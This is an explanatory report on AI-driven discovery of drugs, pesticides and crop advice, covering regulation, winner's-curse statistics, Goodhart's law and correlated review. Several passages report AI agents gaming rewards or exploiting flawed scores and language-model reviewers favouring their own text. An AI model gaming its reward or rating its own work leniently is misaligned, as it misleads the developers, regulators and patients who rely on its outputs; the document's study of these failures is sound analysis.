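# AI-driven discovery in drug development and agriculture, and the risks of using its results without independent review

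## How AI discovery pipelines work and what independent review checks

AI-driven discovery uses machine-learning models to find or design new products, chiefly medicines, pesticides and crop varieties, and to produce advice for farmers on what to sow or spray. The models are part of a discovery pipeline, a chain of models and experiments that turns data into a candidate. A candidate is a molecule, variety or recommendation that a developer takes forward for testing or use. Drug companies have used software to sort molecules for decades. Newer pipelines use models for more of the steps, and in some recent systems the model also selects the next experiment.

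A candidate is a prediction about what will happen in a patient or a field, and developers spend years testing whether it is right. The law requires some of these tests, and regulators read the results. Companies run other tests for their own purposes and do not have to show anyone the results. How far to trust an AI-derived product depends a good deal on which tests it has passed and who checked them. Independent review is a check by people who did not produce the result and do not profit from it, using data or tests that were not used to tune the pipeline.

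### From data to a drug

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein whose activity helps cause or sustain a disease. To choose a target, developers use models that analyze gene-activity measurements, genetic studies and the text of papers and grant applications, then rank proteins by the strength of their link to the disease. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, reports in *AI Meets IPF* that it chose the protein TNIK this way as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. At this stage, the evidence mostly shows association. Phase 1 trials mainly test the molecule, so whether blocking the protein helps patients remains unknown until Phase 2 trials test the hypothesis about the target, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains.

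The next step is to find a molecule that acts on the target. A model can screen a large library of known structures, predicting how well each will bind, or it can generate new structures. Chemists then measure the binding in the laboratory. To become a drug, a molecule must also reach the right tissue in sufficient quantity, have little effect on other proteins and do no unacceptable harm. Shaywitz (2026) notes in *AI in Drug R&D* that public databases hold more than a million molecules with known biological activity, while marketed drugs number only in the thousands.

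Other models, trained on measurements of earlier compounds, therefore predict a drug's absorption, distribution, metabolism and excretion (together ADME, its passage through the body), as well as its toxicity. All these numbers are proxies, quantities that developers can measure quickly and optimise in place of the outcome that matters. Binding strength stands in for benefit, and damage to cultured liver cells stands in for damage to a liver. Shaywitz stresses that researchers often poorly understand how a proxy relates to the outcome. Measuring a weak proxy more precisely does not make it a better guide to that outcome.

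Chemists make the best-scoring molecules and run assays, which are laboratory tests of a compound's effect. The results go back into the models, and the cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing starts again. Developers have begun to automate the whole cycle. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of the field, describes one such system, Tippy, as a team of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools over many steps.

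This feedback improves the molecules, but once an assay's results have steered the design, a good score on the same assay is weak evidence. External validation avoids this problem by testing a model on data from places or times not used in building it. This matters in biology because, as Shaywitz points out, what looks like the same experiment can give a materially different answer in another laboratory. He also warns against relying on a model's overall score. Of two models with nearly equal scores, one may be better at spotting the few compounds worth pursuing and the other at rejecting compounds with defects. So a validation result means little without the context of use, the specific decision that the model's output supports.

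Once the developer has chosen a molecule, nonclinical studies test its safety in animals and cells, mainly to establish a safe starting dose for the first people to take the drug. RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations* lists studies of single and repeated dosing, genetic damage, cancer, fertility and the development of offspring. AI models can help decide which compounds enter these studies and can flag likely problems. The studies themselves measure the drug's effect on the animal or cell and the amount of drug in the animal's blood. Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* gives 2 to 6.5 years for the laboratory and animal work together.

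In the United States the developer must then file an Investigational New Drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), containing the animal data, manufacturing information and the plan of the trial. The agency has 30 days to review it and can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the study. FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for the public, gives these typical figures for the trials that follow:

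| Phase | People | Length | What the trial measures | Share moving on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects, how the body handles the drug | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early evidence of benefit, further side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Benefit in a defined population, less common side effects | 25–30% |

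Multiplying the shares together gives an estimate that 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs entering Phase 1 get through all three phases. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a similar figure of 7.9% for the share that wins approval.

AI plays a smaller part in the trials. Shaywitz expects it to help with finding patients, choosing sites, drafting documents and managing data, but the disease determines how soon a trial can produce a result. Gaps between trials add more time. The industry's median time for the whole clinical stage was 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which supplies data and trial services to drug companies. In the same series, the median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 years in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

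Claims about speed should be compared with those ten years. Insilico says it takes 13 months on average to go from starting a project to nominating a candidate, against an industry norm of 2.5 to 4 years. If both figures are right, this saves 17 to 35 months. The saving is useful, but all of it comes before the first human dose, and the rise in the clinical median between 2024 and 2025 would cancel most of the 17 months.

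Clinical trials also use proxies, called surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for how patients feel, function or survive. For example, Insilico's Phase 2a trial of rentosertib, its drug against TNIK, measured lung volume over 12 weeks as a surrogate. Surrogates shorten trials, but a drug can improve the measurement without helping the patient.

The number of large trials a drug needs is changing. *Step 3* still says that two controlled trials are expected before a marketing application. In February 2026, two of the FDA's top officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. Confirmatory evidence can include mechanistic science or animal models. An AI developer could presumably take some of that evidence from the work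 that produced the candidate, and it would then confirm less than a second trial would. According to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, the officials kept the option of asking for two trials, for instance when the outcome is a surrogate.

To seek approval, the developer submits reports on all its studies, from preclinical work to Phase 3. According to FDA's *Step 4*, specialists review the sections in their own field, inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data, and the agency decides within 6 to 10 months of accepting a complete application.

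After a product is approved and in use, regulators and companies collect and analyse data on its harms, a process called post-market surveillance. This is necessary because trials are small compared with the population that will take the drug. If a side effect occurs in one person in 10,000 and all 3,000 participants in a large trial take the drug, there is roughly a 74% chance that none of them will experience it. A trial can also end too early to detect harms with a long latency, meaning those that appear long after exposure.

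### Pesticides, crop varieties and farm advice

Pesticide discovery starts much like drug discovery. Chemists look for a molecule that disables a protein in an insect, weed or fungus, and models help them balance potency against cost and safety. Syngenta says it uses around 50 predictive models to optimise about 15 properties at once, according to AgNavigator's *How Syngenta is using AI to reinvent agricultural innovation*. Researchers spray the compound on potted plants in a greenhouse and record how many pests die and whether the crop is damaged. They then repeat the test in field trials across sites and seasons, where weather and soil vary, and also measure yield.

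To assess harm, further studies measure how much of the chemical remains on the harvested crop (residue studies) and how it affects organisms such as bees, fish, birds and earthworms (ecotoxicity studies). The company submits the results to a regulator, which decides whether to register the pesticide. In the United States, the regulator is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA's *Cost Estimates of Studies Required for Pesticide Registration* (2024) lists an average price for each test, down to $300 for the disclosure of ingredients.

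A new pesticide took an average of 11.4 years to reach the market in 2020–2023, down from 12.3 years in 2014–2019, and cost $307 million, according to a study for CropLife International, an industry association, summarised in Food Industry Network's *Getting new pesticides to market still a long and expensive process*. Field development accounts for about $59 million of that cost, according to AgroLatam. Seed Today's *Crop protection product development averages 11.4 years, study finds* reports that discovery has become more efficient, but that the study attributes the long overall timeline to increasingly complex regulatory data requirements. The association's members have an interest in lighter rules, so this explanation deserves more caution than the study's averages. Still, the pattern resembles the one in drug development, where computation has improved the early stages but most of the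 time is spent on later ones.

One large difference from drug development is that pesticide developers run no counterpart to Phase 3 trials in people. Regulators estimate the risk to farm workers and consumers mainly from animal studies and exposure calculations, so more remains to be learned from observation after registration.

In crop breeding, models predict from a seedling's DNA how the grown plant will perform, so breeders can discard most seedlings without growing them to harvest. Breeders measure yield, quality and disease resistance in plots at several sites over several seasons. Development time varies with the crop and the method. For genetically modified traits, AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration* (2024) gives 16.5 years from discovery to market, up from 13.1 a decade earlier, although the cost fell.

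Farm recommendations have by far the shortest route from model to user. A model takes in photographs, sensor readings, weather data or a typed question and returns advice, and the developer can release the software as soon as it runs. Syngenta says growers in India have downloaded one such app, its Cropwise Grower, more than four million times. The outcomes that matter are the farm's harvest and income at the end of the season, but the developer may never measure them.

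### Three degrees of AI involvement

These pipelines differ in how much of the reasoning people leave to AI. In the least automated ones, AI ranks options that people supply. *The expanding role of artificial intelligence in personalised medicine* describes an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the company BenevolentAI used its system to search papers and trial data for existing drugs that might help. The system identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug whose safety doctors already knew a good deal about, and clinical trials later confirmed its benefit.

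At the next degree of AI involvement, AI designs the candidate, so nobody has any experience with it in people. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) reports that the small companies it examined most often used AI to design a molecule against a known target. Fewer used it to find the target, and only a handful did both.

In the most automated pipelines, AI also proposes the hypothesis and interprets the experiment. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) uses the term "AI scientist" for an agent that generates hypotheses, plans experiments and carries out research end to end with minimal human supervision. *El Agente Fármaco* (2026) presents a system of this general type for early drug discovery. The system uses intermediate results to choose the next calculation, revise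 its selection of candidates and fetch further evidence. Many company tools are much less autonomous. AstraZeneca's ChatInvent, for example, helps chemists design molecules and plan their synthesis, and Drug Target Review classes it as a decision aid.

Sorting known candidates and proposing hypotheses overlap in practice. A model that ranks proteins as possible targets is sorting a list of known genes, but the whole project then depends on the hypothesis that the top-ranked protein is a good target.

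Each degree gives a reviewer more to check. If the system ranks a list, the reviewer checks whether the data support the order. A newly designed molecule has no safety record, so one has to be built from scratch. When the system also interprets the experimental results, the reviewer has to go back to the raw measurements, because the conclusion may share the hypothesis's errors. Simulated tests add another risk. Tomašev and colleagues warn that autonomous agents are good at finding solutions that earn the programmed reward without meeting the real objective. They would use simulations to filter ideas before an experiment, not to replace it. They also expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of physical testing stays high, which would leave laboratories with a growing queue of untested ideas.

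### Why "AI-discovered" has no agreed definition

Companies and researchers use the label "AI-discovered" for products with any of these degrees of AI involvement. The best-known study of success rates, by Jayatunga and colleagues, covered 75 compounds from AI-focused companies. According to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine in Chronic Kidney Disease*, the study counted new small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines, as well as old drugs for which AI had found a new use and compounds aimed at targets that AI had found. *Computer-aided drug discovery* uses a still broader definition and lists programmes in which AI tools contributed to early discovery or optimisation. Roland's analysis included only programmes with verified AI involvement and left out the broad group in which it is only reported.

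Part of the difficulty is that AI has no clear boundary as a category. Andrew Radin, a drug company executive, remarked in Drug Discovery News' *Seeking intelligence* that the AI toolbox includes logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that comes with Microsoft Excel, and that nobody used to claim an AI discovery for using it. Patent law has no ready test either. US courts look for "conception", the formation of a definite and complete idea of the invention in the inventor's mind. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?* describes how hard this standard is to apply when both chemists and models contribute to a compound.

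Success rates for AI-derived drugs depend on whether the definition includes old drugs with new uses. An old drug is already known to be tolerably safe in people, so it should pass Phase 1 more easily than a new molecule, whatever AI contributed. Repurposed drugs made up most of the AI-derived clinical pipeline before 2020 and around 15% by 2023, according to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*. A success rate that pools them with designed molecules is a poor measure of how well AI designs molecules.

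### What counts as independent review

Independent review has three elements. The reviewers must not have made the product or have a share in its profits. They must use different data, which means external validation for a model and tests that did not guide the design for a product. They must also have the power to stop or delay release, because otherwise their objections can be ignored even when they are correct.

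US law supplies these elements unevenly along the way from computer to user:

| Step | Different people | Different data | Power to stop release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of target, design of molecule, discovery assays | Not required | Not required | Developer only |
| Nonclinical drug safety studies | Separate quality unit inside the testing facility, then FDA | New animal and cell data from the developer | FDA, before the first human trial |
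| Phases 1 to 3 | FDA follows the trials | New human data from the developer | FDA, by clinical hold |
| Drug approval | FDA reviewers and inspectors, sometimes outside advisers | Mostly the developer's own studies | FDA |
| Drug on the market | FDA, with reports from doctors and patients | New data from ordinary use | FDA |
| Pesticide safety studies and registration | Separate quality unit, then EPA | New field and animal data from the applicant | EPA |
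| Conventionally bred crop variety | Generally not required | Generally not required | Developer |
| Farm recommendation | Generally not required | Generally not required | Developer; the farmer can ignore it |

The quality unit in the table is part of good laboratory practice, the rules for running and recording safety studies. For drugs, the regulation reproduced in FindLaw (2025) requires this unit to be "entirely separate from and independent of" the staff who direct and conduct the study. The regulation for pesticide studies uses the same wording (FindLaw, 2025). But the unit works for the testing facility and reports to its management, and its task is to confirm that the study followed the rules, not to judge whether it was the right study to run.

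Researchers generally do not follow good laboratory practice standards when they study how a compound acts on its target, because these studies belong to the discovery phase, according to the NIH Clinical Center, the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. Developers use AI mostly in this phase. The FDA will eventually see the developer's account of the studies, but no outsider has to examine the model, the candidates it rejected or the data behind its ranking before the company commits to a molecule.

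For drugs, this arrangement is reasonable in some respects. If a medicine proves safe and effective in well-run trials, it hardly matters to patients how the company found it, and reviewing every discarded idea would cost a great deal for little protection. But this reasoning assumes that the later trials can detect earlier errors and that someone outside the company reads them carefully. Even at approval, the FDA works largely from data that the developer collected and paid for. Its advisory committees include independent experts, but the agency convenes them only when it sees a question that calls for them.

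Farm recommendations do not go through later trials that could catch errors. Syngenta's researchers say that farmers want to make the final decision themselves, but the company also presents its app as a source of knowledge that used to require a specialist. The last person to check a recommendation is therefore often a farmer who has no specialist to ask.

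## Why a high-scoring candidate can hide a defect

By the time a regulator or farmer makes the last check on a candidate, it has usually beaten thousands of alternatives on a score. The winner is probably better than the average candidate, but it is also probably worse than its score suggests, and it may do more harm than the average candidate in ways the score didn't measure. Both problems follow from simple statistics and can occur even when everyone has done their job properly.

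### Half of a top score can be error

Suppose that a candidate's score is its true value plus an error. The true value could be how strongly a molecule binds to its target, and the error could come from a noisy assay or an inaccurate model. Measure both from the average candidate, so that each averages zero. Suppose also that the error has no relation to the true value and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For a candidate with score s:

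expected true value = s × var(true) / (var(true) + var(error))

Here var means variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts true value from score, which equals the covariance of the two (how much they vary together) divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is var(true) because the error is unrelated to the true value. The denominator is the variance of the score because the variances of unrelated quantities add up.

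If a pipeline scores 10,000 candidates, and true value and error each have a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 5.4 units. By the formula, about half of that, 2.7 units, is true value and the rest is error.

The selection has still worked, since only about 1 candidate in 300 has a true value of 2.7 or more. But a developer who takes the score at face value expects twice the benefit the molecule is likely to deliver. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. Plant breeders allow for it with the breeder's equation. It predicts the gain in the next generation by multiplying the measured advantage of the chosen parents by heritability, the share of the variation that offspring inherit.

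Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of tasks. In their pre-registered study, the final score exceeded accuracy on fresh tasks by 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop used 16 tasks for selection. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points, because more data per candidate reduces the error in its score. Testing on 64 tasks not used for selection removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

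### How selection can raise an unmeasured harm

Selection also affects properties that nobody measured. Suppose some harm has a correlation of 0.3 with the score, so that it rises by an average of 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of score. The top-scoring candidate among 10,000 is 3.85 standard deviations above average in score, so its expected harm is about 1.2 standard deviations above average. If the worst 5% of all candidates are too harmful to use, the top-scoring candidate has roughly a 30% chance of being one of them.

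| Candidates scored | Average top score | Expected true value of the winner | Expected harm of the winner, in standard deviations above average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

A larger search therefore finds a better candidate by true value, and also a more harmful one.

Such a correlation can arise from the way a score works. Docking programs fit a computer model of a molecule into a model of the protein and score the contact between them. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* explains that a generator rewarded for its docking scores may attach long, flexible carbon chains, because these touch more of the protein and so raise the score. The chains also make the molecule worse at crossing membranes and harder to manufacture.

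If the harm were uncorrelated with the score, the top-scoring candidate would be no more harmful than the average candidate, and if the correlation were negative, it would be safer. If nobody has measured the harm, the developer does not know how it correlates with the score.

### Goodhart's law

These problems are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. A common paraphrase is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

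The calculation above is an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. But it is predictable, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart to overcome, because a Bayesian correction can shrink each score by the right amount. If every score has the same error variance, though, the correction makes the forecasts more accurate without changing the ranking, so the developer still selects the same molecule.

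Extremal Goodhart, which is harder to anticipate, occurs when selection pushes candidates into a range where the proxy no longer predicts the goal. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a correlation without understanding its cause. For instance, a protein may be more active in diseased tissue because the disease activates it, and a drug that blocks the protein would then not treat the disease. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people respond to the measure. A contractor paid for each candidate nominated, for example, has a reason to choose lenient tests.

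*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage done by hard optimisation depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. If the distribution is normal, such errors are so rare that a higher score still indicates a higher true value. If they are more common, further optimisation can become useless for the true goal, or can even make it worse.

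Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked libraries of up to 1.7 billion molecules against three receptors. As the libraries grew, the scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily, but the best score improved faster than the rest. The researchers inspected the highest-scoring molecules and found that they ranked so high because of flaws in the scoring, not because they fit the receptor unusually well. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, over 98% of the top 100 had an incorrect arrangement of hydrogen atoms and bonds.

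Their simplified example shows why library size matters. Suppose that 1 molecule in 100,000 gets a falsely excellent score. A library of a million molecules then contains 10 such artefacts, and a library of a billion contains 10,000. If a laboratory can make only the 100 top-scoring molecules, 10 of its picks from the smaller library would be artefacts, as would all 100 from the larger one. The usual control tests tend to miss these artefacts because they are so rare. The artefacts also differ from one protein to the next, so fixing one flaw may not help with the next target.

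Larger libraries are still useful. Lyu and colleagues note that docking scores correlated with the experimental hit rate for the two receptors where chemists had tested about 500 molecules across the range of scores. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, a library of 2.6 billion molecules yielded more potent compounds than a library of 7 million, though the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller one. The artefacts are concentrated at the very top of the ranking and almost disappear below rank 100,000. Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest picking molecules from several bands of the ranking, which in their simulations of large libraries cut the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

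A generative model can produce many more molecules of whatever kind its score overrates, whereas a screen can only rank those already in a library. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* therefore treats a flawed score as more dangerous when it steers generation than when chemists use it only to rank finished designs. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) warns that when AI agents exploit a flawed score, the molecules they produce may be toxic or unstable.

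### Why predictions weaken on unfamiliar molecules

So far every candidate has had the same error variance. In practice, a model is usually more accurate on molecules that resemble its training data. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between that data and the cases on which people use the model. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested models that predict molecular properties and found that even the best model's average error was three times as large outside the range of its training data as inside it.

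*Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models* (2025) reports a smaller gap for lipophilicity, a molecule's tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water. The error was 0.514 on the validation set and 0.843 on the test set, 64% higher. The paper uses the gap to illustrate how poorly models handle unfamiliar structures. But developers often use a validation set to choose between versions of a model, so part of the gap may be another case of the winner's curse.

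A model with a low average error can still make large errors on unusual molecules. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains how this happens in models with regularization, a technique that keeps estimates close to a default where data are scarce. Regularization keeps predictions stable but biases them for rare inputs, which are too few for the bias to change the average error on past data much. An optimiser searching for the highest prediction can still find those inputs. A toxicity model of this kind might predict near-average toxicity for an unfamiliar poison.

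For example, suppose half of the candidates resemble the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the other half are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 2. True values have a standard deviation of 1 in both halves. A candidate with a score of 4 then has an expected true value of 3.2 if it is familiar but only 0.8 if it is unfamiliar. Because their scores are more spread out, unfamiliar candidates are also about 200 times as likely to reach a score of 4 and would fill nearly the whole top of the list.

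Discovery pipelines are designed to find unfamiliar molecules, because a company cannot patent a molecule that someone has already described, and pests evolve resistance to the chemicals farmers already use. Screening libraries have also shifted toward unfamiliar molecules. In the collection of 3.5 million purchasable molecules that Lyu and colleagues examined, 0.42% were practically identical to a drug, a natural product or a metabolite, compared with 0.000022% in a library of 3.1 billion molecules that chemists could make to order.

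A novel molecule can work, and the compounds that proved active in five large docking campaigns were unlike known biological molecules. But a toxicity model has few similar molecules to learn from when it assesses a novel one.

One remedy is to keep the search within a model's applicability domain, the region of chemistry where its predictions have a given reliability. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, tried this on inhibitors of EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs target. They used three models to predict activity, metabolic stability and the ability to cross membranes, and gave a design no reward unless it was similar enough to the training data of all three. Without this rule, the predicted properties improved while the designs became very different from known inhibitors. The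 designs produced under the rule had high predicted values and included an approved drug.

The three models were trained on different data, so their domains might not have overlapped if the similarity requirement had been too strict. The method therefore searches for the strictest requirement that still leaves good molecules to find.

*Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (Medina and Janet, 2026) lets the generator account for the uncertainty of each prediction. In computer tests at AstraZeneca, this raised the share of proposed hits that were real from 0.5 to 0.75 and nearly doubled the number of real hits. Neither method can help with a harm that the pipeline has no model for.

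### What a trial without harm can rule out

Human trials can reveal defects not reflected in the score if the harm is common enough. If a drug harms each user with probability p, the chance that nobody in a trial of n people is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence range for the risk when nobody in the trial is harmed, a result known as the rule of three.

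| People taking the drug without harm | Highest risk still consistent with the result | Harmed per million users at that risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 6%, or about 1 in 17 | 60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000 | 30 |

The 12-week trial of rentosertib had 71 patients, some of them on placebo, so it was close to the size in the first row. Even a large Phase 3 trial usually gives the drug to only some of its participants, so n is smaller than the total number of participants.

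The rule works best for unusual harms that doctors would recognise as an effect of the drug. If a harm is also common among people who do not take the drug, some cases will occur in any large trial, so researchers have to compare groups. Suppose that 1% of patients have a heart attack each year and that a drug raises this to 1.5%. In a one-year trial with 1,500 people in each group, researchers would expect about 15 heart attacks without the drug and 22 or 23 with it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in five. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that its maker withdrew after years on the market, raised the risk of heart attacks.

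A trial that finds no harm puts an upper limit on the risk only for the period it covered, so a larger sample cannot rule out harms that appear later. If a drug causes liver failure in 1% of users, but never in the first two years, a 12-week trial of 100,000 users would find no cases, though about 1,000 of them would develop it later. For a delayed harm, n is the number of people followed past the delay. If a trial has 3,000 users but follows only 200 of them for more than two years and finds no cases, the upper limit on the risk of this harm is 1.5%, not 0.1%.

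Following 300 people for ten years gives as many person-years as following 3,000 people for one year, but the two are equivalent only if the risk stays constant over time.

In agriculture, the number of seasons often limits the number of independent tests. Plots at twenty sites in one summer may share a drought or mild weather, so they count as much less than twenty independent tests. If a new variety does well in three independent seasons, an exact version of the calculation gives an upper limit of 63% for the share of seasons in which it would fail. Breeders narrow this range by using what they know about related varieties and by deliberately exposing plants to drought or disease.

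### When reviewers make the same mistakes

An obvious response to all this is to add reviewers. How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same defects as the first. If each check misses a share p of defects and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that gets past both is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two checks each miss a defect with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the probability that both would miss it if they were independent. The second is the covariance of their errors, which is the correlation times p(1 − p), the variance of a variable that is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. If p is 10%, one check would let through 100 of 1,000 defective candidates on average, two independent checks would let through 10, and two checks with a correlation of 0.5 would let through 55.

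Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps less and less. The correlation between pairs of reviewers does not fully determine how many defects a larger group would miss, but under a common statistical model (the beta-binomial), five such reviewers would still miss about 1 in 40, compared with 1 in 100,000 for five independent reviewers.

A second check can also share errors with the score that selected the candidate. The winner in the earlier example scored 5.4, and half of that was error. An independent test of equal quality would give it 2.7 on average, so the developer would notice the drop. If the errors of the test and the score have a correlation of 0.5, the average result is 4.1, and the candidate looks much better confirmed than it is. This could happen when the models that produced the score and the test result learned from the same database.

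Shared errors are a particular concern when AI systems review research done by AI. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) points out that the reviewing agent often uses the same model family as the agent that did the work. It summarises experiments by Panickssery and colleagues in which language models recognised their own text and rated it higher. Fine-tuning experiments indicated that the recognition caused the higher ratings.

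Two later studies weaken this finding but do not overturn it. One attributes much of the preference to real differences in quality. In the other, about half of the cases that had seemed significant remained so when the judge could not tell whose text it was rating. A reviewer can also give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Dong and Chen cite a comparison of 21 AI judges in which two commercially deployed ones were highly consistent on repeated tests but severely biased by the order in which they saw the answers.

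Using a reviewer model from another company should reduce self-preference, but may not remove errors that models share. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four providers to propose new hypotheses based on about 100 papers. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 effectively distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. In biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

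This experiment measured how models propose ideas, but models that propose similar ideas could still catch different errors. Dong and Chen call shared blind spots a plausible conjecture, since the companies probably train on much of the same public text. None of these studies gives a figure for the correlation, so the 0.5 above is only an illustration.

There is also some evidence that automated reviewers help. Dong and Chen describe a chemistry project in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude did the calculations and an agent based on an OpenAI model audited them. Over 21 audits, the process raised 23 distinct problems, and later audits confirmed fixes for 20 of them. The project had no comparison group, so it is unknown how many of these problems would have been found anyway, and an audit confirming a fix is weaker evidence than an outside test. In another case, an AI audit found that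 the blinding in the researchers' own experiment had failed, and they corrected their results.

The formula suggests adding checks whose errors are independent of the first reviewer's, even if they are less accurate. A second reviewer cuts the missed defects from 10% to 5.5% even with a correlation of 0.5, but a much cruder check that misses 30% of defects would cut them to 3% if its errors were independent. Dong and Chen's system accordingly runs plain scripts to check units, file formats and the origin of data before any model reads the work, and no model can overrule a failure. These scripts cannot determine whether a molecule is safe, but they are unlikely to make the same errors as a language model.

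A laboratory test is even more independent. Li (2026) argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that without such a test, a prediction shows only that a candidate scores well under the model.

### When these models are too pessimistic

The 10,000-candidate calculation assumes that a developer scores every candidate once and picks the highest scorer. Drug companies usually advance a group of compounds and measure them again. If the developer averaged two independent measurements of equal quality for every candidate, error would make up a third of the winner's score on average, down from half, and the winner's expected true value would rise from 2.7 to 3.1. Repeating the measurement only for the leading candidates would give most of that gain.

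Measuring the harm helps even more. Suppose a toxicity test has a correlation of 0.8 with the actual harm and its errors are unrelated to the main score. A developer can subtract enough of the toxicity result from the main score to make the combined score uncorrelated with the harm. The winner then has average harm instead of harm 1.2 standard deviations above average, and its main score is only about 7% lower. This is the argument for multi-objective design, in which a pipeline optimises safety and potency together. With poorer toxicity data, such as a test whose correlation with actual harm is only 0.3, the same protection would lower the winner's main score by about a third.

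The rule of three is also cautious by design, because it gives an upper limit on the risk. A trial without harm is just as consistent with no risk. Long experience with similar drugs can justify a lower estimate.

Other assumptions make the calculations too optimistic. Hu and Tang found that assuming a normal distribution overstated the reliability of scores when extreme effects were more common than that distribution predicts. The formula for expected true value also assumes that errors are unrelated to true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and separates the cases by how strong the effect is, but a developer would still need to know how errors are distributed among the best-scoring candidates, for which there are few measurements. Toxicity data can also be missing. Cell and animal tests can provide data on many acute harms before the developer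 chooses a molecule, but there may be no data to include in the score for a harm that takes years to appear in people.

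## Laboratory tests of AI-generated hypotheses and molecules

Laboratory experiments are often the first way to check an AI-generated idea without relying on the model that proposed it. In 2025 and 2026, several groups published such experiments, mostly on existing compounds that an AI system had suggested for a new disease. The results show whether a compound has an effect in cells and, in a few cases, in mice. They also started an argument about how new the suggestions were, because language models learn from the scientific literature, which may already contain the answer.

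### Robin and a drug for dry macular degeneration

Age-related macular degeneration destroys central vision, and its dry form has few treatments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robin* how a set of AI agents suggested a possible drug for it. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built the system. Two of its agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and another, Finch, analyses experimental data.

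The researchers gave Robin the name of the disease, macular degeneration. Robin drew on 151 papers to propose ten mechanisms that might contribute to it, each with a cell experiment for testing drugs. A separate language model compared the proposals two at a time and gave the top rank to one about phagocytosis, the process by which a cell swallows and digests material. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells called the retinal pigment epithelium uses phagocytosis to clear away fragments that the light-sensing cells shed. The layer does this less well in people with macular degeneration, so Robin proposed looking for a drug that increases phagocytosis. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and named 30 candidate drugs, which the same language model ranked.

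The preprint credits Robin with "fully automating the key intellectual steps" of science, but people made several decisions that affected the result. They picked treatments from the ranked list, chose the concentrations, ran every experiment and told Finch what type of analysis to do. Robin had recommended feeding the retinal cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the laboratory used dyed particles of *E. coli* bacteria because these were available. Retinal cells may not take up bacterial particles in the same way as they take up those fragments.

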